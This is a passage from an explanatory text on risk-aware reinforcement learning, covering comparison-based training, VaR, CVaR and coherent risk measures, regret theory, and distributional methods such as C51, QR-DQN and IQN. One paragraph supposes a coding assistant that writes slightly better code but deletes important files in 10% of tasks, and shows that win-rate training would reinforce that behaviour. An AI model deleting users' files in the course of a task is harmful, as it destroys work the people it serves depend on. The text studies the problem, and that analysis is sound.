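Second-order dominance does identify a best policy here, R. Its running totals are 3, 8 and 15, compared with 2, 6 and 15 for P and 1, 7 and 15 for Q, so it dominates both. Every risk-averse person would therefore find R at least as good as Q, even though Q usually beats R.

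### Training on comparisons alone

For many tasks, people find it easier to say which of two results is better than to give each a score. Developers of language models therefore often train them on comparisons. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, studies an algorithm that receives only comparisons, not rewards. An agent makes several attempts from the same starting state. The algorithm reinforces each action in an attempt according to how often that attempt did better than the others from that point on, minus how often it did worse.

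Yu proves that when outcomes are random, comparing actions by how often they win can favour an action with a lower average reward. In his example, one action always gives a reward of 0. The other gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, for a mean of −1.1. The risky action wins 90% of comparisons with the safe one and loses 10%, a net win rate of 0.8, so training moves the agent towards it despite its lower mean.

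More comparisons wouldn't correct this, because the labels would be the same whether the loss were 1 or a million. Comparisons favour the risky action whenever it loses less than half the time, but its mean is positive only if it loses less than about 4.8% of the time. Comparisons and means can't favour opposite actions if one action's reward distribution first-order stochastically dominates the other's, because the dominating action has the higher mean and wins at least as often as it loses.

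Numerical rewards don't always solve the problem either. GRPO, a common form of group-relative training, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Yu found that GRPO also chose the action with the lower mean in all 20 runs. Only a version without the division chose the safe action. The division limits how much a large loss can count. In a group of eight attempts with four rewards of 1, three of 0 and one loss, a loss of 2 gets a normalised score of about −2.3, and a loss of 20 gets only −2.6.

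Suppose a coding assistant writes slightly better code than a cautious alternative in 90% of tasks but deletes important files in the other 10%. A judge comparing the results would prefer the first assistant nine times out of ten, and training on its win rate would reinforce the behaviour that causes the deletions. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons wouldn't necessarily help, because a judge who always prefers an unchanged folder to a deleted one gives the same label whether the folder held a draft or the only copy of a company's accounts. If rare, severe failures matter, training needs some information about severity, such as a numerical penalty for those failures.

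Comparisons still have practical advantages. Yu proves that the optimal policy is stable under training on comparisons when outcomes are deterministic. In four simulated control tasks, he found no significant difference between this training and GRPO with numerical rewards, although the results were precise enough to establish equivalence in only one. A language model that judged descriptions of simulated moon landings agreed with the true returns on 66% of pairs when it compared the two descriptions directly, but on only 55% when it scored each separately.

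Yu then used a smaller language model's comparisons to train a lander to come down on the left half of the pad, which the original reward didn't require. Of the episodes that didn't end in a crash, 99% ended on the left. But only 27% of episodes ended in a successful landing, compared with 92% when the lander learned from error-free comparisons. Early in training, almost every attempt crashed, and the language model was little better than chance at identifying the less severe of two similar crashes.

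## Risk measures and whether expected return is enough

Dominance often doesn't rank two policies, and win probability can rank three or more in a cycle. A risk measure, like the expected return, turns each policy's distribution of returns into one number, so developers can rank any set of policies without cycles. Developers still have to decide which number to use, and whether to calculate it for each policy's return or for the difference D.

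### Numbers read from a curve

The simplest risk measure is the threshold probability, P(G ≤ t), the height of the CDF at a return t chosen in advance. Engineers call an upper limit on it a chance constraint. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) describe chance constraints as suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions. They are less suitable for losses of varying size, because lowering a return that is already below t doesn't change the probability.

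VaR has the same weakness. The VaR at level α is above t exactly when P(G ≤ t) is below α, so limiting one limits the other. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one robot controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a level of 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so the second ranks as better. Even so, *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes VaR as the most popular measure of downside risk in finance at the time.

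Written as a formula, CVaR at level α is

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, from 0 to α

It would reject the second controller, because the ten billion falls within the worst 30% of outcomes. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, point out that VaR at 5% is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, although people often describe it as the largest loss they should expect.

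CVaR ignores everything above the α-quantile. Spectral measures relax this by giving every percentile a weight φ(u) that never increases as outcomes improve. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, give the formula

ρ(G) = ∫ F⁻¹(u) φ(u) du, from 0 to 1

where the weights integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of 1/α on the worst α share gives CVaR. Every spectral measure is also a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so a developer can, for example, give half the weight to the mean and half to CVaR at 10%.

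Distortion measures adjust the tail function instead. For returns that are never negative,

ρ(G) = ∫ g(S(t)) dt, from 0 to ∞

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. (If returns can be negative, we can add a constant first and subtract it afterwards.) Choosing g(s) = s gives the mean. Choosing g(s) = s² gives the expected value of the lower return from two independent episodes, because S(t)² is the probability that both exceed t. VaR is also a distortion measure, with a g that jumps from 0 to 1. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, catalogue many such measures that an analyst can calculate from one estimated CDF.

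The entropic measure is

ρ(G) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)]

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. It approaches the mean as β approaches zero and the worst possible return as β grows. For the constant policy A and the gamble B, which returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise, these measures give:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10.4 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 10% | 10 | 3.2 |
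| Expected lower return of two episodes | 10 | 8.9 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 10 | 4.2 |

B's advantage in the mean is small enough that giving CVaR about 3% of the weight removes it.

### Coherence

With so many measures available, it helps to ask what a sensible one must satisfy. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. They then ask what rules the agency should follow in setting the deposit. Artzner and colleagues had proposed four axioms for finance in the 1990s, and a measure that satisfies all four is called coherent. In terms of returns, where a higher score is better, the axioms are:

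1. **Monotonicity.** If X is at least as high as Y in all circumstances, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
2. **Translation invariance.** Adding a constant c to every return adds c to the score.
3. **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
4. **Superadditivity.** ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Finance papers usually count losses, which reverses the inequality in the fourth axiom, so they call the axiom subadditivity. Under this axiom, combining two risks never makes the total worse than the sum of the two, because one may do well when the other does badly.

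VaR fails this axiom. Acerbi and colleagues describe two bonds that never default together. Each pays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2%, and 100 otherwise.

| | One bond | Sum of two separate scores | Both bonds held together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 5% | 90 | 180 | 170 |
| CVaR at 5% | 78 | 156 | 170 |

Each bond has a 3% chance of paying 70, so its 5% quantile is 90. Someone who holds both has a 6% chance that one of them pays 70, so the 5% quantile of the total is 170. An investor who used VaR would therefore prefer two units of the same bond, whose total has a 5% quantile of 180, even though both units would default together.

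CVaR satisfies all four axioms. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, refuse to call a measure that fails any of them a risk measure, and compare using VaR to measuring temperature with a barometer. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

Other familiar measures violate different axioms. Adding the variance to the mean cost violates monotonicity. Suppose that under four equally likely disturbances, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. The first never costs more than the second, but it ranks worse because its score is 3.75 and the second's is 3.44. The entropic measure violates positive homogeneity, so its ranking can depend on the units. With β = 0.01, policy B scores slightly higher than A, but if we multiply every return by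 ten and leave β unchanged, B scores 42 and A scores 100.

Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms. Comonotone additivity requires that when two returns always rise and fall together, the score of their sum equals the sum of their scores, since combining them brings no diversification. Law invariance requires two returns with the same distribution to have the same score. They call a measure that satisfies all six axioms a distortion measure. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also applies the term to measures that, like VaR, fail superadditivity.

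They are less sure that superadditivity suits every robot. A humanoid might have one cost for leaning over and another for looking away from its target. It can't perform the two tasks separately, so it isn't clear what the sum of their separate risks would mean.

Coherent measures can also be interpreted as caution about the probabilities, because each one equals the lowest expected return over some set of probability distributions. Kallus notes that for CVaR at level α, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 10%, that factor is 10, so B's crash probability can rise from 5% to 50%, which gives a mean of −4, the CVaR we calculated earlier. A developer who judges B by this number is acting as if it might crash in half of all episodes. That could be reasonable for a policy with little testing, but it seems excessive if a million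 episodes have confirmed the 5% rate.

### Two risk scores and the risk of switching

Superadditivity also tells us how the CVaR of D relates to the CVaRs of the two policies. Suppose an analyst has 100 paired episodes and picks the ten in which B's return is lowest. In each of them, B's return is A's return plus D. The average of A's returns over these ten episodes can't be lower than the average of A's own ten worst returns, and the same is true of D. So CVaR(B) ≥ CVaR(A) + CVaR(D), which rearranges to

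CVaR(D) ≤ CVaR(B) − CVaR(A)

Acerbi and Tasche use this argument for samples, and Acerbi and colleagues prove the general case, including distributions with jumps.

In the ten-value example, A's worst tenth averages 0 and B's averages 1, so the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is 1 under the same-rank coupling, −1 under the shifted coupling, −6 under the independent coupling and −8 under the opposite-rank coupling. Comparing the two risk scores therefore never overstates the tail risk of switching, but it can badly understate it. The candidate can "improve CVaR by 1" even if a tenth of episodes lose 8 points each.

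Swapping A and B shows that the difference in CVaR also can't exceed the average of the best α share of D. The difference therefore lies between the average of D's worst α share and the average of its best α share, but the two return curves alone don't show where.

The two sides are equal when A's worst episodes are also the ones with the lowest D. They are always equal if A is constant. For the constant and the gamble, both sides are −14 at the 10% level.

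The inequality holds for every coherent measure but not for VaR. Suppose the baseline holds one of the two bonds and the candidate holds both. D is then the payment from the second bond, and its VaR at 5% is 90. The policies' VaRs differ by only 170 − 90 = 80, so comparing them makes the switch look worse than it is.

### Do averages settle the matter?

The case for looking beyond expected return assumes that people can reasonably care about how returns vary. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that passengers would not be satisfied with a car that avoids crashing only on average. They also reject considering only the worst case, since a car that did so would never leave the garage.

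One objection is that anyone who runs a policy often enough receives roughly the average, which is true if gains and losses add up. Over 1,000 independent episodes, policy A returns a total of 10,000 and policy B returns an average total of 10,400. B has about a 96% chance of finishing ahead, although around 50 of its episodes end in a crash.

The argument relies on the episodes being independent. If the engineer doesn't know whether B's crash rate is 2% or 8%, running more episodes won't average out that uncertainty. B's total will be close to either 11,360 or 9,440, depending on which rate is correct.

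It also relies on the company being able to continue after a loss. If the first crash destroys the robot, a 5% failure rate gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of losing it within 20 episodes. Over a planned 100 episodes, B's expected total would be about 207, compared with 1,000 for A.

This comparison still uses a mean. The mistake was to average over single episodes when the real outcome is the total from the whole run, including the episodes that the robot never gets to attempt. That is a good reason to choose the length of an episode carefully. But the original argument for the mean still fails, because a company with one robot gets only one run. With no series of runs over which good and bad luck could balance, the company still has to decide how much risk to accept.

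### Can the reward include the risk aversion?

Another objection is that developers can still compare policies by mean return if they change the reward. If −20 is too mild a penalty for a crash, they can score it as −60, which lowers B's mean to 8.4, below A's. More generally, they can choose a utility function u and maximise the average of u(G). Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs this way can become "cost function hacking", in which careless changes make the robot behave irrationally.

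The objection holds in principle for people whose preferences follow expected utility, but it fails for CVaR, because no utility function reproduces CVaR's ranking of all policies. At the 10% level, policy B has a CVaR of −4, the same as a policy that always returns −4. Suppose a fair coin is flipped before each episode, with heads meaning the chosen policy is used and tails meaning a certain return of 12. Two policies with equal expected utility would still be equal after this change, because each one's expected utility becomes half its old value plus half the utility of 12. But the coin flip lowers B's crash probability to 2.5%, which raises its CVaR to 4, while the constant policy's CVaR stays at −4.

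CVaR violates the independence axiom, one of the standard assumptions behind expected utility, and an economist might see this as a defect. Majumdar and Pavone note that people's choices in experiments also depart from expected utility, particularly when the probabilities are unknown. This helps explain why someone might want another measure, but it doesn't show that the departures are wise.

CVaR is nevertheless closely related to expected utility. It is the largest value, over all thresholds b, of b minus 1/α times the average shortfall below b. For any fixed b, this expression is the average of a utility function that penalises returns below b, so the policy with the highest CVaR also maximises expected utility for some b. But that b is the α-quantile of the policy's own return, which the developer doesn't know before finding the policy.

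Even a known utility function can be hard to use in reinforcement learning. The standard approach usually adds up a reward from each step, but the utility of a total generally isn't the sum of the utilities of its parts. With a square-root utility, for example, rewards of 9 and 16 have separate utilities that add up to 7, but the utility of their total is 5.

The best action can also depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Suppose a delivery robot gets credit only if its total reaches 10, and on its last step it can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 5 half the time and nothing otherwise. It should take the certain reward if it already has 9 and the gamble if it has 5. If the state records only the robot's location, the policy has to treat both cases the same way. Moghimi and Ku therefore add the accumulated reward and the discount on the next reward to the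 state. A developer can then set each step's reward to the increase in utility, u(new total) − u(old total), and these increases sum to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant.

Exponential utility is an exception when there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past rewards multiply the value of every remaining option by the same factor and don't affect the choice between them. For the other utility functions, the advice to "put it in the reward" works only if the developer also changes the state.

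### Judging each policy or judging the difference

So far, the argument has been about which number to calculate from a return distribution. Law invariance brings in a separate dispute, because it prevents the score of one policy from depending on how its outcomes line up with another's. Consider three policies in a world with three equally likely kinds of day:

| | Dry day | Wet day | Snowy day |
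|---|---|---|---|
| Policy L | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Policy M | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Policy N | 4 | 0 | 8 |

All three policies have the same return distribution, so every law-invariant measure gives them the same score. But switching from L to M lowers the return by 8 on dry days and raises it by 4 on all other days.

According to Kallus, Imbens and Wooldridge hold that a policymaker should choose based on preferences over the two outcome distributions. On this view, switching from L to M makes no difference. This is a natural view for a company that operates one warehouse and experiences all three kinds of weather.

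If the columns are instead three customers, Kallus's objection about who bears the outcomes applies, because the first customer loses 8 every time. D then matters to anyone concerned with the people affected, as does its CVaR, which describes the customers who lose most from the switch.

### Regret and cycles

Regret theory gives a reason to care about D even when one person bears every outcome. Regret here means the feeling of learning that another choice would have turned out better, not the shortfall of a learning algorithm. Bell proposed in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. People may also feel regret, and they may accept a lower financial return to avoid it. He offered the theory both as a description of behaviour and as possible guidance for decisions.

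Loomes and Sugden developed a similar theory. A person compares the outcomes of X and Y in each possible state of the world and chooses X if

Σ pᵢ ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ) > 0

Here pᵢ is the probability of state i, and ψ measures how it feels to receive xᵢ when the alternative would have given yᵢ. If ψ is just the difference xᵢ − yᵢ, the sum is the mean of D, which doesn't depend on the coupling. Regret theory usually assumes that one large difference matters more than several small ones with the same total, which makes the sum depend on the coupling.

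Suppose ψ is the square of the difference, with a minus sign for losses. Comparing L with M gives (64 − 16 − 16)/3, which is positive, so the person prefers L. By the same calculation, they prefer M to N and N to L, which completes a cycle. Win probability produces the opposite cycle, with M preferred to L, because M wins on two days out of three and the size of each win doesn't matter. Squaring reverses this preference because it gives L's one large win more weight than M's two small wins combined.

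Someone with these preferences might pay a small fee to switch from L to N, another to switch from N to M, and a third to switch from M back to L, ending up with the original policy and less money. The problem extends beyond squaring. *Transitive regret* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2011) shows that regret-based preferences that differ from expected utility must be intransitive, meaning they can form cycles like this one.

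People sometimes choose in cycles in experiments. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, describe one by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden with three options:

| | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Second option | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Third option | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A significant number of participants preferred the first option to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the first. One explanation is that missing out on 8 and getting nothing feels much worse than missing out on 4 twice. Bikhchandani and Segal doubt this would hold if the amounts were 1,000 times larger, since people think harder about large decisions. They prove that if the standard formula above produces any cycle, it also produces cycles among options that are very far apart. The formula therefore can't accommodate this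 difference between small and large amounts, so they propose a more general model.

Other evidence suggests that cycles are uncommon even at small stakes. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured each participant's preferences and used them to design choices that should have produced cycles, but found only a few. Prospect theory, which allows outcomes of the same option to affect one another but doesn't allow cycles, predicted the choices better.

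Theorists have also looked for versions of regret that avoid the problem. *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) extends the theory to choices from more than two actions, where pairwise preferences may give no clear winner. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014) shows that some regret-based preferences other than expected utility are transitive if the options are independent and people compare each outcome with the alternative's whole distribution. But this comparison no longer uses the pairing of outcomes, and that pairing was the reason for looking at D.

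Another solution is to allow some pairs to remain unranked. One step in the 2011 proof states that transitive, continuous regret-based preferences treat options with the same distribution as equally good. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) shows that this can fail if the preferences leave some pairs unranked. One counterexample is a preference that never ranks any option as at least as good as another. The 2011 theorem itself assumes that people can rank every pair, so the counterexamples concern only this step in the proof.

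The CVaR inequality supports a more useful incomplete rule, under which a company replaces its current policy only if the CVaR of D is at least zero. If B passes against A, and C passes against B, then C also passes against A, because the difference between C and A is the sum of the other two differences and CVaR is superadditive. The rule also can't lead to a cycle, because every switch that changes any returns raises the mean. This follows because CVaR at any level below 100% is lower than the mean unless D is constant.

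The company can therefore use D without cycling between policies, but it has to know the coupling, and it will often refuse to switch. In the ten-value example at the 10% level, it would accept B under the same-rank coupling and reject it under the other three, even though B dominates A. Among L, M and N, it would keep whichever policy it already had.

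## How distributional reinforcement learning estimates return curves

The simplest way to estimate a policy's return curve is to run the policy many times and record its returns. Distributional reinforcement learning instead learns a curve for every state and action from individual steps, by adding each observed reward to the current estimate of the return that follows. This method, called bootstrapping, lets an agent learn before an episode ends, but an error in one state's estimate spreads to the states that lead to it.

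### One update by hand

If R is the next reward and S′ the next state, the return G from the current state s is R plus γ times the return from S′. The distributional Bellman equation is the recursion for whole distributions described earlier:

G(s) has the same distribution as R + γG(S′)

Because of the Markov assumption, we can work out the CDF separately for each possible reward and next state, then average:

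F_s(t) = E[F_S′((t − R)/γ)]

The curve for a particular action comes from the same equation, with the agent taking that action first and following the policy afterwards.

Suppose a warehouse aisle is either clear or blocked. The robot earns 2 at each step when the aisle is clear and 0 when it is blocked. The aisle is equally likely to be clear or blocked at the next step, whatever its current state, and γ is 0.5. We start by guessing that every return is 0 and apply the equation repeatedly. The values in each cell are equally likely.

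| Updates | Return from "clear" | Return from "blocked" | Largest error at any percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Limit | evenly spread from 2 to 4 | evenly spread from 0 to 2 | 0 |

In the third update for the clear aisle, the reward is 2. If the next state is clear, the current estimates of 2 and 3 become 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. If it is blocked, the estimates of 0 and 1 become 2 and 2.5. Each of the four results has probability 1/4.

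### Which errors shrink

The largest error halves with every update because γ is 0.5. We can compare any two estimates of the same policy's returns by giving both the same reward and next state, then pairing their returns from that state by percentile. The reward cancels when we subtract, and discounting multiplies the remaining difference by γ. An update that always brings two estimates closer by a fixed factor is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the correct answer from any starting guess.

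Whether the update is a contraction depends on how we measure the distance between two curves:

| Distance | What it measures | Factor per update |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | Horizontal gaps between the CDFs, averaged or at their largest | γ |
| Cramér | Square root of the total squared vertical gap | √γ |
| Kolmogorov | Largest vertical gap | No contraction |
| Total variation and Kullback–Leibler | Differences in the probabilities of outcomes | No contraction |

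Bellemare and colleagues proved the Wasserstein result for a fixed policy. The Cramér factor is √γ because discounting narrows the gap between the curves without changing its height. This is also why the Kolmogorov distance may not shrink. For example, if one estimate gives a return of 0 with certainty, another gives 1 with certainty, and all rewards are 0, repeated updates change the second estimate's return to γ, then γ², and so on, which shrinks the horizontal gap between the curves but leaves the largest vertical gap at 1.

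If every percentile of a learned return curve is within 0.01 of its true value, CVaR is also within 0.01, but the estimated probability of falling below a safety threshold can still be very wrong. Suppose a policy always returns exactly 10 and the learned value is 9.99. The estimated probability of a return below 10 is then 1, when the true probability is 0.

These results cover a fixed policy. When the agent is also trying to find the best policy, each update uses the return distribution of the next action with the highest estimated mean, so a tiny error can change which distribution it uses. In an example by Bellemare and colleagues, a first state always leads to a second one, where a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. The risky action has the higher mean, 0.01. If the estimates for its two outcomes are both 0.02 too low, its estimated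 mean is −0.01, so the update uses the safe action and assigns the first state a guaranteed return of 0. The average error across percentiles rises from 0.02 to 1.

Bellemare and colleagues show that the control update is not a contraction in any distance between distributions. The means still converge, and in this example the error in the mean falls from 0.02 to 0.01. If there is a single best policy, the agent eventually identifies it from the means and evaluates a fixed policy from then on. But if two actions have equal means, the learned curve can switch between their distributions forever.

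### Bins, quantiles and sampled levels

Exact updates double the number of possible returns each time in the two-state example, so practical algorithms approximate the curve with a limited set of numbers. C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues introduced, uses 51 fixed return values and learns the probability of each. On Atari games, the values run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. Each update has four steps:

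1. Observe a reward r and a next state, and choose the next action with the highest estimated mean.
2. Replace each possible return z from that action with r + γz, moving anything outside the range to the nearest end.
3. Divide the probability of each new value between the two nearest grid points, giving more to the closer one.
4. Adjust the neural network so that its predicted probabilities move towards the result.

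Dividing the probability this way preserves the mean but spreads the distribution out. On a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 4, a return of 2.5 becomes an equal chance of 2 or 3. If we repeat the updates for the clear aisle on this grid, the estimate settles at 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mean of 3 is correct, but the variance is 0.5 instead of the true 0.33.

Returns outside the range cause a more serious error. Policy B from the earlier example returns 12 or, with probability 5%, −20. C51's Atari grid would record these as 10 and −10, which raises the CVaR at 10% from −4 to 0.

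QR-DQN does the opposite, fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, represent each distribution by N equally likely values, which estimate the quantiles at the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. They train the estimate θ of the quantile at level τ with the quantile loss:

loss = τ × (target − θ) if the target is above θ, and (1 − τ) × (θ − target) if it is below

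For the 10% quantile, each target above the estimate pushes it up by 0.1 units and each target below pushes it down by 0.9. These pushes balance when nine targets fall above the estimate for every one below, which defines the 10% quantile. The estimates can move anywhere, so developers don't need to know the range of returns in advance. Dabney and colleagues prove that the update for a fixed policy, including this approximation, multiplies the largest horizontal gap between two return curves by at most γ.

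The version with the best Atari scores uses a smoothed loss that is quadratic for small errors. This makes training easier, but the curve loses some accuracy because the value that minimizes the loss is generally not the exact quantile.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed levels with a level τ that the network takes as an input. The Implicit Quantile Network (IQN) then outputs the return at that percentile. Training draws random levels between 0 and 1 and applies a smoothed quantile loss to each. Averaging the outputs over random levels between 0 and 1 estimates the mean, and averaging over levels drawn only from 0 to α estimates CVaR, which an agent can also use to choose actions.

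### Why the Atari scores improved

The table gives scores on 57 Atari games as a percentage of a human baseline. DQN (deep Q-network) learns only the mean return of each action, and Rainbow combines C51 with several other improvements.

| | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| C51 (2017) | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN (2017) | 915% | 211% |
| IQN (2018) | 1,019% | 218% |
| Rainbow (2018) | 1,189% | 230% |

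C51's mean score was first published as 1,010% because Bellemare and colleagues had let episodes of the game *Atlantis* run past the usual 30-minute limit. Applying the limit cut the *Atlantis* score from 22,824% to 5,199% and the mean over all 57 games to 701%. The median didn't change. The 2018 paper also lists lower figures for QR-DQN, a mean of 864% and a median of 193%, averaged over three training runs.

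All these agents chose actions by their estimated means and didn't use the extra information about risk, so learning the distribution must have helped them in some other way. Lyle, Bellemare and Castro (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by giving identical experience to two learners, one that learned means and one that learned distributions on a fixed grid.

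When each state and action has its own table entry, a distributional learner and a learner that estimates only the mean return have identical means after every update, for several common update rules. This remains true when they update from single observed steps, and when the distributional learner has to move its results back onto a grid that covers all possible returns. Because their means are the same, the two learners choose the same actions. Distributional learning therefore can't reduce the variance of the estimated means or help find the best action in these settings.

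The equivalence also holds for linear models that adjust the CDF directly. It can fail if the algorithm adjusts individual probabilities instead, or if the model is nonlinear, such as a neural network. The proofs don't cover quantile methods, whose approximation can change the mean.

On two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, distributional learners with linear models did no better than the ordinary learner and often did worse. Having few input features hurt their performance more. With neural networks, C51 generally learned faster than DQN, although both reached the same final score on the pole task. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the network's early layers, together with the softmax function that C51 uses to produce probabilities. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation*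 (2019) supports this view, since its performance guarantee for a linear distributional learner is worse than the guarantee for learning means alone.

With just one random level for the prediction and one for the target, IQN eventually scored about three times as high as DQN on six games. Dabney and colleagues had thought the two might perform about equally. The number of predictions per update therefore can't account for IQN's whole gain, which complicates the popular explanation that predicting a whole distribution helps by giving the network more to learn from.

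### Flow critics and the position in 2026

Newer work mostly uses learned distributions as critics, which estimate returns while another part of the agent chooses actions. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes refinements of IQN, including networks that prevent a lower percentile from having a higher return than an upper one. *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) combines a distributional critic with a policy that can represent several good actions in the same state. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates tail probabilities directly from a group of sampled attempts, without learning a return distribution, and uses them to weight the policy's updates.

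A flow critic generates returns rather than listing them. It starts with a random number and changes it in small steps to produce a sampled return. A neural network sets the direction and speed of the change. Standard training pairs each starting number with a randomly chosen target return. If the targets are −20 and 12, the network may be trained to move the same starting number toward −20 in one update and toward 12 in the next, so it learns a movement between the two.

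*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Groom, Darvariu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by sorting. Its method, FlowIQN, pairs the lowest random starting number with the lowest target return, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. This is the same-rank coupling, applied to random numbers and one policy's returns instead of two policies' returns. Groom and colleagues prove that, with this pairing, the training loss limits the Wasserstein error of each update, provided the network's output doesn't change too sharply.

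One test of the effect gave an agent a choice between a safe action with a higher mean and a risky action with a higher 90th percentile. The agent's goal was to maximize the 90th percentile, so the risky action was correct. With two steps per sample, the sorted critic always chose correctly, while an otherwise identical unsorted critic did so 12% of the time. With 32 steps, the unsorted critic improved to 57%. IQN and C51 always chose correctly.

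A second test compared learned return distributions with the returns from runs of one fixed policy in a simulated robot task. The error is a Wasserstein distance, so lower is better. The last column gives success rates for agents trained on recorded data in the same environment. CODAC is another quantile method, and Value Flows is an earlier flow critic.

| | Error in the return distribution | Success rate |
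|---|---|---|
| C51 | 12.2 | – |
| CODAC | 16.4 | 55% |
| IQN | 16.7 | 59% |
| FlowIQN | 18.6 | 56–59% |
| Value Flows | 54.2 | 57% |

The oldest method was the most accurate in this test. Value Flows had about three times the error of IQN but nearly the same success rate, so a high success rate is poor evidence that an agent's return curves are accurate. Across the wider set of robot tasks, no method was consistently best.

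FlowIQN also has a weakness when transitions are random. Each recorded step contains only one next state, so FlowIQN never sorts targets from different next states together. Groom and colleagues explain that the critic then averages the quantile functions for the possible next states, which understates the spread. In the two-state example, this averaging would halve the spread at every update until the critic predicted a guaranteed return of 3 from a clear aisle and 1 from a blocked one. The means would be right, but all the information about risk would be lost. The problem doesn't arise in their robot tasks, where transitions are deterministic. C51 and the quantile losses avoid it because they combine the probabilities from different next states rather than averaging the returns.

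### How accurate the tails are

A Wasserstein error that averages over all percentiles is a poor measure of accuracy on rare outcomes. An average error of 0.1 could mean that every percentile is off by 0.1, or that the worst 1% of returns is off by 10 and everything else is correct. Dabney and colleagues compared their quantile method's estimates with the returns from 1,000 runs of a policy in a small grid world and found that the average error fell as learning progressed. But only about ten of those runs belong to the worst 1%, so even the reference curve is uncertain in that range.

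Small errors can also accumulate. Groom and colleagues give the general rule for a fixed policy:

new error ≤ γ × old error + error from the latest update

If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error can approach ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, errors of 0.1 per update could add up to 10. This is a worst case, and errors in different directions may partly cancel.

For rare crashes, they may not cancel at all. Suppose an episode has up to 100 steps with no discounting, and the robot has a 0.2% chance of crashing at each step. A crash ends the episode with a return of −20, and an episode without a crash returns 12. The probability of a crash during the episode is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

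With 200 quantiles, QR-DQN's lowest is at 0.25%. The crash probability at the final step is 0.2%, so every quantile is 12 and the crash disappears from the estimate. At the step before, the target combines a new 0.2% chance of a crash with a next-state estimate that contains none, so the crash disappears again. This repeats back to the start, where the learned curve shows a guaranteed return of 12. A fixed grid that included −20 and 12 would give the correct crash probability of 18%. IQN has no lowest level because it samples levels at random, but at each step only one in 500 of them would fall in the part of the curve that contains the crash.

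*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test for this kind of failure. One of the test's two objectives usually has an average return of 60, but a rare branch lowers that average to −80. In the harder version, the branch is two steps further from the starting state.

Theory gives some guarantees, but they are weakest for long tasks. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) prove in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the squared Cramér error of C51's approximation is at most the grid spacing divided by 1 − γ, if all returns lie within the grid. In the two-state example with whole-number bins, this limit is 2 and the actual error is about 0.04. With C51's Atari grid and the usual γ of 0.99, the limit is 0.4/0.01 = 40. That grid is 20 wide, so the squared Cramér distance between two distributions on it can't exceed 20,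 and the guarantee is uninformative. Rowland and colleagues also prove that learning from samples converges when each update mixes the old and new distributions, but their proof doesn't cover the loss C51 uses.

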